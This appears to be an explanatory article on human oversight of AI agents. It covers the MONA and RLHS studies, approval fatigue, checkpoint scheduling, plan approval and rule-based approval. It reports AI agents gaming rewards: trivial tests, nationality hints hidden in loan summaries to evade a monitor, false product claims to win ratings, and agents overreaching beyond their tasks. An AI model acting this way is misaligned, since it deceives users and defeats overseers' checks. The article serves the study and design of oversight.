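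The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationalities made no difference. Training did not credit its summaries for the decisions that followed, which gave the agent no reason to hide hints in them. Both agents received the same feedback from the monitor and on the final decision, and their training differed only in how it assigned credit.

### What MONA costs and what later tests found

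MONA can't reward a brilliant action that the overseer fails to appreciate. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be excellent. The researchers think an agent trained with MONA would struggle to learn such a move. They developed MONA for future systems whose strategies people may not understand, and don't recommend it for current systems, whose mistakes people can usually still detect and correct.

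An agent can still become better than its overseer. Suppose the approval equals the future reward that an expert would collect by taking over after the current step. An agent that always picks the best next step by that measure does at least as well as the expert, because it can always choose the step the expert would have chosen. If the approval is instead based on optimal actions after the current step, the agent also acts optimally. Both results assume accurate estimates and perfect training.

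An agent that earns less reward in training can still do better work. In another experiment, an agent wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on tests that the agents hadn't written.

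MONA doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing code that recognises the expected tests and prints the right answers. The agent also still has an incentive to make its current action look better than it is. The researchers therefore advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately.

The quality of the approval is the main open question. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) studied it in a small grid world from the original MONA paper. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but it can earn extra reward by blocking a camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. In the original team's released results, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time with ordinary reinforcement learning and never with MONA, which produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. The approvals used with MONA came from a perfect solution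 to the task, which a real overseer wouldn't have.

Heath replaced the perfect approvals with approvals from simple models that had learned from examples. The best of these agents never cheated, but it did what it should only 11.9% of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training also lasted only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. The method's success with perfect approvals may therefore not carry over to imperfect ones, but the experiment can't show whether longer training would make the agent competent, dishonest or both.

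### Showing evaluators the consequences first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, took the opposite approach and tried to spare evaluators from having to predict consequences. In ordinary training on human feedback, people often rate a chatbot's advice immediately, so the chatbot can raise its ratings by making them too optimistic, even if the advice later turns out badly. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, uses another AI model to simulate what the user does with the advice and what happens next. The evaluator sees the simulated outcome before rating the advice.

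The researchers tested the method on chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could choose one of three products or buy nothing. Only the chatbot could see the product details, so the customer had to ask for them. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. The score for buying a suitable product was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the customer paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

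During training, a large language model played both the customer and the evaluator. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution, while one trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes said that none of the televisions did. In the second chatbot's training, a false promise could still persuade the simulated customer to buy, but the evaluator would find out about the missing feature before rating the advice.

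The researchers then recruited 200 people to use chatbots trained in these two ways. They randomly assigned ten people to each chatbot in each of ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy and again after the buyers learned whether the product had the required feature. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

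| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Participants were at first about equally satisfied with both chatbots, even though one led them to decisions that were worse on average than buying nothing. Their first ratings of the chatbot trained on simulated outcomes correlated with the true value of their decisions. For the other, the researchers found no significant correlation. Approval given before the outcome is known can therefore be informative when the AI is honest, but much less so once the AI has been trained to get that approval.

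The simulation didn't have to be very accurate. In a separate test with simulated customers and a smaller chatbot, decisions had an average value of −0.71 after training on immediate ratings and 0.18 after training with a large model as the simulator. With the chatbot's own, weaker model as the simulator, the value was 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that the simulator's mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot told the customer, so the chatbot can't gain by encouraging those mistakes.

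How far ahead the simulation looks matters more when harm is slow to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that if evaluators see N steps of consequences, the comparison between two ways of behaving can be wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1. If each step counts 10% less than the one before (γ = 0.9), looking 50 steps ahead reduces the possible error to about 0.05. If each step counts only 1% less, reaching the same error takes about 760 steps. The shopping task needed very little foresight, since the relevant consequence was whether the product had the required feature. The researchers acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more sophisticated simulations.

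### What each method assumes about foresight

MONA relies on overseers to recognise useful steps in advance, and the agent gets no reward for benefits they can't foresee. With hindsight simulation, people don't need to predict outcomes well, but they do need to judge an outcome well once they see it, and the simulator needs to show them whatever makes it good or bad.

Neither method handles the other's test case well. The false promise about the television is a single answer, so MONA wouldn't stop a chatbot from learning to make it if the overseer believed the promise. In the loan task, the final decision looks correct, but the agent reached it through a biased summary. An evaluator who saw only the decision would reward that summary.

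The MONA researchers tested something close to this. They gave each summary to a separate model that didn't change during training, had it decide on the loan, and used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though training still treated each step separately. The researchers cite this result as an argument against hindsight feedback for very capable future systems. They prefer to have overseers predict an action's value without seeing what follows, and to use other methods against deception within a single answer. However, the approvals in this test came from an automatic score, and a person who compared the summaries of otherwise identical Welsh and English applications might have noticed the bias.

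A developer can show approvers the simulated consequences of an action without training the agent on their decisions. Before an agent deletes a folder, for example, the software can do a dry run and list the files that would disappear, so the approver has less to predict. If the developer also rewards the agent for getting approval, the agent has a reason to look for deletions whose harm doesn't show up in the dry run. The developer then has to weigh the risk that an approver without the simulation won't foresee the harm against the risk that the agent will learn what the simulation leaves out.

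## How repetition and rarity turn approval into habit

A dry run that lists the files an agent is about to delete only helps if the approver reads the list. Someone who has just approved 40 harmless requests may not read it. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session than early on. People were answering permission requests on websites and phones long before AI agents existed, and researchers have studied how they answer.

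The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* (2019) that consent means most when requests are infrequent, the possible harm is vivid, and the person has a reason to take each choice seriously. All three conditions usually hold for a patient deciding whether to have an operation, but none holds for a developer who answers 50 one-line prompts a day and whose customers would suffer most of the harm from a mistake.

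These conditions come from legal argument, not experiments, and a designer needs to know which one matters most. A clearer prompt should help people who approve blindly because they can't tell what they are agreeing to, but those who do so because they have answered the same question many times may soon ignore the clearer prompt too.

### What the consent studies compared

People may accept a software licence unread because it is hard to understand, because they see licences often, because each one looks much like the last, or because refusing means going without the software. To separate these causes, a study has to change one and keep the others fixed, which some of the best-known studies didn't do.

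In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read no more than a small part of it. The wording of a licence can't put off someone who never opens it, although past experience with unreadable licences may have done so. In an earlier version of the study, with 66 companies, Bakos and colleagues found that shoppers were more likely to open the licence if the company was small or the product was slightly suspicious, such as freeware, so people seem to read more when they expect trouble.

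In 2011, Android phones showed people a list of permissions before they installed an app, and they could accept them all or cancel. For *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones in a laboratory. In the survey, 17.5% said they had looked at the permissions the last time they downloaded an app. Of the 24 laboratory participants who had installed apps before without help, 4 looked at the list, 10 knew about it but didn't look, and 10 didn't know it existed.

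The list was certainly hard to understand. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered all three questions about permissions correctly. Permission to place phone calls appeared under the large heading "Services that cost you money". Of the people asked about it, 35% knew that it let the app place calls, and 32% thought it let the app charge purchases to their credit card.

But the study can't show that opacity caused the inattention. About 90% of apps triggered the permissions list, so people also saw it constantly. Of the ten people who knew about the list but didn't look at it, three said they used to, which suggests fatigue. Respondents who reported looking at permissions answered more questions correctly (30% against 19%), but it's unclear whether looking improved their understanding or people who already understood the list were more likely to look.

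*Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) reports an experiment in which 80,000 users of an online privacy tool each saw one of 12 versions of a consent dialog. Users consented less often when the request was polite or the button text made it clear that they had a choice. The more a dialog resembled a licence agreement, the more blindly users accepted it. Böhme and Köpsell conclude that years of compulsory licence screens had trained people to click yes. Their experiment is good evidence that familiarity and an apparent lack of choice matter, but they didn't vary how many such screens people had seen before.

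### Browser warnings and the cost of false alarms

Akhawe and Felt (2013) found in *Alice in Warningland*, the largest of these studies, that people heed many warnings. They measured how often people clicked through to the website after seeing a security warning, using data on 25.4 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
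| The site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser can't verify the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The first two kinds of warning were almost always correct, but the third often appeared because an honest website had set up its security certificate badly. Someone who heeds most malware warnings and ignores most certificate warnings may therefore be responding sensibly to both, so neither a high click-through rate nor a high rate of approving an AI's actions proves carelessness.

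Chrome also repeated the certificate warning on every visit, whereas Firefox could remember an exception. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one faulty site and visits another nine times. The person makes the same two decisions in either browser, but the click-through rate is 90% in Chrome and 50% in Firefox. An agent's approval rate likewise depends on whether it offers "allow and remember".

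Some of the data looks like habit. Chrome's most common certificate error, an unknown issuer, accounted for 56% of certificate warnings, and people clicked through 82% of the time. Expired certificates accounted for 18%, and people clicked through 57% of the time. About half of the click-throughs took less than 1.7 seconds for an unknown issuer and less than 2.7 seconds for an expired certificate. Akhawe and Felt read this as warning fatigue. However, the errors weren't assigned at random, so something other than repetition may explain the difference. For example, an expired certificate may surprise people because the site used to work.

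The two browsers also differed in how visible they made the specific error. Chrome named it in the main warning, and the click-through rate varied by 24 percentage points between error types. Firefox named it only behind a link and in a later dialog, where the rate at which people confirmed they wanted to continue varied by only about 8 points between the common types. People can't respond to the type of error if they don't see it. The comparison is loose, though, because the Firefox figures cover only people who had already clicked past the main warning.

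Few people looked for the missing details. Users clicked "Help me understand" on 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings, and nobody in the Firefox data opened "Technical Details". If an approval prompt puts the recipient or the list of affected files behind a "show more" link, most people probably won't click it.

Extra clicks didn't obviously make people more careful either. Chrome's malware warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, but Chrome users bypassed it more often. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people decide once and that further clicks rarely change their minds. They didn't design the study to test this, but the result is a reason to doubt that adding "Are you sure?" to an approval step will make people much more careful.

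### Experiments on repetition

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell much less when the warning's appearance changed each time.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, extended this to a five-day working week and added eye tracking. Attention declined over the week and recovered only partly overnight. They also ran a three-week field experiment in which people saw permission warnings while installing apps on their own devices. People heeded the warnings less as the weeks went on, but the decline was smaller among those whose warnings changed appearance.

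The changes included a red background, a warning symbol, and animations that made the warning jiggle or zoom. None of these makes the text easier to understand, so the benefit must have come from making the warning less familiar. This is the best evidence that familiarity reduces attention even when the text is no harder to understand.

Paying less attention to a message you have read many times can be reasonable, but you may then miss a change in one that looks the same. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested this in two online experiments, which Vance and colleagues summarise. In the 2013 experiment, people saw a dialog repeatedly in quick succession before its contents changed, and only 14% noticed the change immediately. The 2014 experiment compared four levels of frequency and found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed immediately to about a third.

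This is direct evidence that frequency causes inattention, but Vance and colleagues object that such experiments show participants an unrealistic number of warnings in one short session. An agent can produce prompts at a similar pace, so the objection is weaker for agents than for browser warnings.

A field experiment with a slower pace found no such effect. In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) had Americans install a browser extension that showed them cookie banners for a week. They randomly assigned people to see a banner at most once every 10 minutes or once every 60 minutes. Among the 563 people in the main analysis, the 10-minute group accepted all cookies 0.9 percentage points more often than the 60-minute group, with a 95% interval from about 6 points less to 8 points more.

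Several things could explain why this result differs from the laboratory results. The 10-minute group saw banners on 53% of the sites they visited and the 60-minute group on 30%, and the researchers acknowledge that this difference may be too small to produce fatigue. Participants had probably also seen hundreds of cookie banners before the study, so both groups may already have had the habit. Cookie choices are also largely a matter of preference, so someone can give the same answer every time without being careless. The experiment recorded people's answers but did not test whether they could still spot a harmful request.

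Behaviour did change over the week. For every ten additional sites a person visited, they became 2.3 percentage points more likely to close the banner without choosing and 2.0 points less likely to accept all cookies. Closing the banner took the least thought, and 52% of participants wrongly believed that it meant rejecting cookies. When an AI agent asks for approval, the answer that takes the least thought is usually yes, because saying no stops the work. Designers who expect approvers to get tired can at least make ignoring or dismissing a prompt count as a refusal.

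The answers a banner offered affected acceptance far more than frequency did. When the banner required an extra click to reach "accept all", acceptance fell from about 59% to 15%. In *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of 82,890 visitors to a German shopping website, people accepted more often when the notice offered a yes or no than when it let them choose by category.

### How strong the case against opacity is

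The table shows which of the four possible causes each study varied.

| Study | Opacity | Frequency | Familiarity | Lack of an alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakos and colleagues | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Felt and colleagues | Measured only | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied |
| Böhme and Köpsell | Not varied | Not varied | Varied | Varied through wording |
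| Akhawe and Felt | Differed between browsers | Differed between errors | Not varied | Not varied |
| Anderson and colleagues; Vance and colleagues | Not varied | Everyone saw repeats | Varied | Not varied |
| Bravo-Lillo and colleagues (2014) | Not varied | Varied | Not separated from frequency | Not varied |
| Farronato and colleagues | Not varied | Varied | Not varied | Varied through extra clicks |

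The experimental evidence in these studies is mostly about familiarity, frequency and the available answers. People often cite the studies to argue that opaque requests produce empty consent, but none made the same request clearer for some people than for others and then tested whether the clearer version helped them tell good requests from bad ones.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment with four approval screens comes much closer, because people approved far fewer unsafe requests when they could also see the user's instruction and the full log. So hiding that information makes approvals less informative. But each participant judged only 12 requests, which is too few to form a lasting habit.

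A stronger claim is that months of unreadable prompts lead people to stop reading even the readable ones. This is plausible, but testing it would take a longer experiment. A company could randomly give some developers prompts that list an action's effects and others the raw command, vary how many prompts each group sees, and then plant unacceptable actions a month later.

### When it makes sense not to read

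Skipping a prompt doesn't have to be a lapse of attention. The time it is worth spending on one is roughly

base rate × chance that reading reveals the problem × time lost if the problem gets through

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, a developer who reads the requests catches half of the harmful ones, and each one approved takes two hours to repair. Reading then saves an average of 0.001 × 0.5 × 7,200 seconds, or 3.6 seconds, of repair time per request. If reading a request takes 30 seconds, the developer spends less time overall by clicking yes without reading. Reading saves time overall only if more than one request in 120 is harmful.

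In this calculation, an unclear prompt reduces the benefit of reading, just as the rarity of harmful requests does. If the prompt is so unclear that reading catches only a tenth of the harmful requests, the benefit falls to 0.7 seconds. People rarely do this calculation, but the shoppers who opened the licences of suspicious sellers acted as if they had.

The formula also explains why Richards and Hartzog want people to have a reason to take each choice seriously. If the company would lose 1,000 hours in total to a harmful action, reading each prompt is worth 30 minutes to the company but only 3.6 seconds to a developer who will personally lose two hours. Telling the developer to be more careful doesn't change this incentive.

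### Why rare problems are easier to miss

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects, and varied only how often a tool appeared. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

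The prevalence effect is different from the effect of frequent requests. An approver who gets only two prompts a day but hasn't seen a bad one for a year still faces a very low base rate of bad requests. Asking less often doesn't raise that rate unless the remaining requests are riskier.

In follow-up experiments, published as *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people became less willing to report one, though no worse at telling one from its surroundings. Suppose the same shift happens to Reviewer A from the earlier example, who refuses 80% of harmful requests and 5% of safe ones. If A now refuses only 1% of safe requests but can still tell safe from harmful equally well (a d′ of about 2.5), A's catch rate falls to 56%, and the likelihood ratio of A's approvals rises from 0.21 to 0.44.

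From A's point of view, this is an improvement. In 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, A used to make about 52 mistakes, nearly all of them needless refusals, and now makes about 14. Colleagues complain less and the agent works faster. But the number of harmful actions that get through has risen from about 2 to more than 4. Someone who counts all mistakes equally will drift toward approving more requests, even without becoming tired or careless.

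The percentages come from people searching pictures, so they won't carry over directly to people reading commands. But the effect is a reason to distrust catch rates from tests in which bad requests are common, such as the tests by Hossain and colleagues and by Yan. At a workplace where one request in 1,000 is harmful, the same people using the same screens would probably catch a smaller share of the harmful requests.

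Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies that failed, but short practice periods worked. During practice, targets were common and people learned after each answer whether they had been right. They then stayed more willing to report targets when these became rare again. The equivalent for an approval step would be a few minutes of practice on planted actions with immediate feedback, perhaps at the start of a shift. Nobody in these experiments was approving an agent's actions, so a team that tries this should measure whether it helps.

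### Judges who approve search warrants

Even professionals with training and a legal duty to review may approve out of habit. In Utah, police officers can apply for search warrants electronically, and the system records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley analysed more than 33,000 of these reviews in *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025). Judges approved 98% of the applications, and more than 93% on first submission. The median review took three minutes, and judges approved one application in ten within 60 seconds of opening it.

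The 98% approval rate proves little by itself. Officers know that a judge will read their applications, so they may drop weak cases before submitting them, and a review that discourages bad requests can be valuable even if it rarely ends in refusal. Some applications also succeeded only after the judge had sent them back. Review might similarly discourage an AI agent from making bad requests, but only if its developer trains it on refusals.

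The review times are more worrying. A minute may be enough for a short, routine application, but it leaves little time to question an officer's account of why a search is justified. To find out how much the judges missed, experienced lawyers would have to assess a sample of approved applications without a time limit. Without that check, the study shows that trained people with a serious duty can review very quickly, but not what share of flawed applications they catch.

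### What developers say about their own habits

In a survey published in November 2026, Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Sixty-four percent said they often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet and connected tools, so developers seem to take some account of risk.

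Being careful with code made little difference. Of the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. With about 100 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. But developers who inspected diffs, which show the changes an agent has made to each file, were less likely to skip close review for four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check.

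Developers who knew of problems with agents reported less careful review. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving actions less carefully than other developers did, for six of the seven types of action.

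Hearing about an incident probably doesn't make people careless. Wu and colleagues suggest that experienced developers may rely on watching the agent and interrupting it instead of studying each prompt. Some people may also tick more boxes in any survey. Still, the results suggest that a training session about past incidents is unlikely to be enough.

All of these figures are self-reports from people who volunteered for a survey. Approving without close review can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action. The survey also had no questions about rules that let some actions run automatically.

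Wu and colleagues also found evidence that approval depends on more than the task. Developers rated how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning, on a scale from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variance in these ratings, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. Developers were most cautious on average about planning, but 13% still let the agent do it independently, and 12% closely supervised even testing.

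That leaves 70.3% of the variance unexplained. Some of it is measurement error, but some may come from differences in which activities each developer supervises closely, such as testing for one and documentation for another. Activities are also a crude proxy for the features that make approval informative, since "testing" includes running both a harmless script and one that can delete a database. Many agents have one permission setting for a whole session, which makes it hard to vary autonomy by task. The survey measured how much freedom people gave their agents, not how well they judged requests.

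The cookie experiment has a similar split. Based on the variation that Farronato and colleagues report in whether people accepted all cookies, differences between people account for about 43% of what the banner's design didn't explain, and differences between websites account for less than 2%. Yet moving one button changed acceptance by 44 percentage points. A small share for websites or activities therefore doesn't mean that redesigning a prompt will have a small effect, because the share only reflects how much those websites or activities happened to differ.

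Two developers with the same agent, prompts and project may review very differently, so one careful volunteer's catch rate is weak evidence of how well the whole team reviews. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams decide together which actions can run freely and which need approval, instead of leaving it to each developer's habits.

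## Choosing what to approve: actions, plans, checkpoints or rules

A team that decides in advance which actions can run freely, as Wu and colleagues recommend, changes what a single approval covers. At the `npm test` prompt, approval covers one command. Approval can also cover a plan the agent hasn't started, a stretch of finished work, or every future action of a certain kind.

| Unit of approval | What the approver judges | What the approver can easily miss |
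|---|---|---|
| Action | One command, message or payment before it runs | Harm that builds up over several actions |
| Plan | The goal and the intended steps before any of them run | Surprises along the way, and departures from the plan |
| Checkpoint | The results of all the steps since the last check | Nothing in principle, but some steps may be impossible to undo |
| Rule | A whole class of future actions | Cases that don't fit the class |

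Someone who approves actions one at a time can allow a forbidden result when each step is permitted, as in Hossain and colleagues' invoice example. Approving a larger unit lets the person see related steps together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes as one diff. *Osprey* (2025), a system for running agents on a particle accelerator, shows operators a complete plan before the agent uses any tool, and they can approve, edit or reject individual steps.

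Teams can use more than one unit of approval. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes developers who set limits before delegating a task, draft plans with the agent, watch it work and review the result.

### Where to put checkpoints

If an agent makes a mistake in step 3 of a 30-step task and the user checks only at the end, the agent may have to redo nearly everything. If the user checks all 30 steps, the agent saves them little work. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out which schedule of checks between these extremes takes the least time.

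The researchers first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks, including planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most people followed the same sequence. They compared the final screen with what they wanted (confirm), went through the steps from the beginning until they found the first wrong one (diagnose), told the agent how to fix it (correct), and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). A frequent fault was a log entry that didn't match the screen, such as one that listed a click on July 4th when the screenshot showed July 9th.

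The researchers turned this sequence into an equation. Suppose the user knows that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from then on is

T[i, j] = confirm + P(all right) × V[j] + Σ P(m is the first wrong step) × (diagnose + correct + redo + V[m − 1])

V[j] is the expected remaining time after step j if all later checks are placed optimally. The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j.

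The user always spends the confirmation time. If all steps since the last check are right, only V[j] remains. If step m is the first wrong one, the user inspects steps i + 1 to m, explains the correction, and waits while the agent redoes steps m to j. The user knows that everything up to step m − 1 is right, so V[m − 1] remains. The new attempt at step m can fail again, with the same probability as before.

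In the researchers' example, an agent carries out five steps, with success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Confirming, inspecting one step and redoing one step each take one unit of time. The calculation leaves out the agent's first run through the steps and the user's explanations, because on average they take the same time under every schedule.

It starts at the end. After step 4, the only option is to run step 5 and check it:

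V[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (1 + 1 + V[4]), so V[4] = 1.3 / 0.85 ≈ 1.53

The 0.15 is the chance that step 5 is wrong, in which case the user inspects one step, the agent redoes one step, and they are back where they were. Working backwards in the same way gives 3.22 units after step 2 and 5.48 after step 1. For a first check after step 2, the equation is then

V[0] = 1 + 0.49 × 3.22 + 0.30 × (3 + V[0]) + 0.21 × (3 + 5.48), so V[0] ≈ 7.5

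There is a 49% chance that both steps are right. There is a 30% chance that step 1 is wrong, which requires one inspection and two redone steps, and a 21% chance that only step 2 is wrong, which requires two inspections and one redone step.

| Checks after steps | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 2 and 5 | 7.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 5 | 8.3 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 9.0 |
| 5 only | 9.7 |

The best schedule has one check after the two least reliable steps and another at the end. Zhou and colleagues give a schedule with more checks, after steps 2, 3 and 5 once step 1 is verified, but their printed equation doesn't produce it from these numbers. In both schedules, the later checks are further apart because the later steps fail less often.

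As agents improve, this method schedules fewer checks. If every step succeeded 99% of the time, a single check at the end would take about 1.4 units, and any schedule with an extra check would take more than 2. Fewer checks make sense if a mistake only wastes time. But if step 3 sends a payment to the wrong account, the check after step 5 comes too late. Zhou and colleagues suggest counting money and risk as well as time when measuring the harm from an error, and requiring a check at high-stakes actions regardless of the agent's accuracy.

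### The test with 48 people

To test the schedule, the researchers had 48 people from a university community supervise a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each person did every kind of task both ways, with the model's intermediate checks and with only a final check.

The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Time fell by 17% for shopping, 16% for *Overcooked* and 7% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks, 7 preferred a single check at the end, and 2 had no preference.

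Nearly all the benefit of intermediate checks came when the agent went wrong early. The checks reduced the time taken by about 29% for early errors and about 2% for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider.

Nobody in the test confirmed every step, so the test shows only that the schedule beats a single check at the end. Errors were also more common than the model's success rates imply, occurring in six of each person's seven trials rather than in about two-thirds of tasks. With a more reliable agent, the schedule would have less repeated work to save.

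### When people look but don't see the error

In this model, a user who checks a wrong result always notices the error, but real users don't always. In the study of eight people, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of these were hotel bookings where it was debatable what counted as wrong. In the other three, people noticed that something had gone wrong in *Overcooked* but didn't find the first error, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself.

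The effect of a lower catch rate is easy to add. Suppose a step succeeds with probability p, and the user catches an error with probability c. A caught error leads to another attempt, while a missed one stays. The chance that the step ends up right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c))

For a step with p = 0.7 and a catch rate of 50%, this is 0.7 / 0.85, or 82%. Multiplying the results for all five steps gives the chance that the whole task is right.

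| Catch rate | Tasks that end with an unnoticed error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0% |
| 87.5% | 15% |
| 80% | 23% |
| 50% | 46% |
| 0% | 68% |

(Missing 5 errors in 40 trials corresponds to a catch rate of 87.5% at most, since some trials may have had no error.)

These figures are the same for all four schedules as long as users who miss an error at one check don't go back to it at the next. Zhou and colleagues similarly assume that users treat everything before the last check as verified. Under this assumption, extra checks save time but leave just as many errors in the finished work, unless they also make errors easier to notice. They might, since two steps are easier to review than five. If shorter stretches raised the catch rate from 50% to 80%, the share of tasks with an unnoticed error would fall by half. The reported times and preferences can't show whether shorter stretches have this effect.

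Another reason time is a misleading measure here is that a user who approves everything at one final check spends one unit on supervision instead of 9.7. The total is lower because nobody diagnoses the missed errors or redoes the work. So a team that adopts checkpoints to save time should also plant errors and count how many of them people catch.

The planted errors should include some with no obvious signs. The programming tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained a blatant defect, a silent one or none, and participants wore eye-tracking glasses so the researchers could compare where people looked with what they found. A redesigned interface may not help much with silent defects. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that theirs helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

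### What approving a plan changes

A plan lets the approver object before the agent acts. If an agent plans to move customer records to a new server and delete the old copies the same day, the approver can ask it to wait a week before deleting them. An approver who saw only the delete command might have taken it for routine cleanup.

But the agent often can't write a good plan without exploring first. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) suggests approving in stages. The user first allows limited exploration. The agent then uses what it learns to look for a plan that needs no further permissions, and it must request any extra permission separately. For the server move, the agent could read folder names and sizes before planning, but couldn't open the records or delete anything.

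In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants oversee agents on live websites using four strategies, some of them plan-based. The strategies differed in how people delegated the work and how closely they were involved. Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action was visible, people using those strategies weren't correspondingly better at intervening successfully.

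These outcomes need to be measured separately. Suppose agents take a problematic action in 40 of 100 sessions without a plan and in 20 of 100 with one, and people successfully correct 30% of those actions in both cases. Uncorrected problems fall by half, from 28 to 14, because the plan lowers the base rate of problematic actions. People are no better at telling a bad action from a good one, and the catch rate during the work stays at 30%.

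Asking an agent for a plan can lower the base rate of trouble even if nobody rejects a plan. Writing the plan may make the agent more careful, and a user who edits it gives the agent better instructions. Anyone evaluating plan approval should therefore compare how often the agent causes trouble with and without it, and also count the faulty plans that people reject.

Chen and colleagues report that intervention also depended on whether people could tell, while the agent was working, that a risky moment needed their judgement. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised web agents on pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching between the two, and they often missed actions because the page changed so quickly. When supervision did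 protect participants, it was often because they stopped the whole task after the agent did something unexpected.

Approving a plan shouldn't be the approver's last chance to object. If the plan says "book the cheapest suitable flight", the software can still pause before the agent pays for the flight it has found. The approver then sees the airline, date and price, which weren't known when they approved the plan.

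The number of comments people make on a plan doesn't show how well they reviewed it. *Waypoint* (2026) compared a coding agent's built-in plan mode with a tool that let developers comment on the plan and edit it directly. Across 16 sessions with each, the researchers counted 83 interventions with the tool and 54 with the built-in mode, but participants started 21 rounds of revision with each. The interventions included requests for more detail, complaints about presentation and endorsements, so the counts are as hard to interpret as the 39% rejection rate for Claude Code's plans. Fourteen of the 16 participants also spent longer reviewing with the new tool, which is worthwhile only if the plans improve or people catch more faults.

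### Rules written in advance

Rules could spare people most of the prompts. Someone who never wants an agent to read their private messages can say so once. Yan tested this in August 2026. The study had 113 participants in three groups, one of which was the 34 people who judged each of the 18 actions in the simulated day. All three groups faced the same seven cases of overreach, meaning actions that went beyond the task.

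For another 44 participants, an AI model had sorted the actions beforehand. It let 8 run and passed 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. Before the day began, the remaining 35 participants set rules for whether the agent should go ahead, ask first or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as adding a trip to the calendar, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

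| | Approve every action | Model decides when to ask | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that were overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
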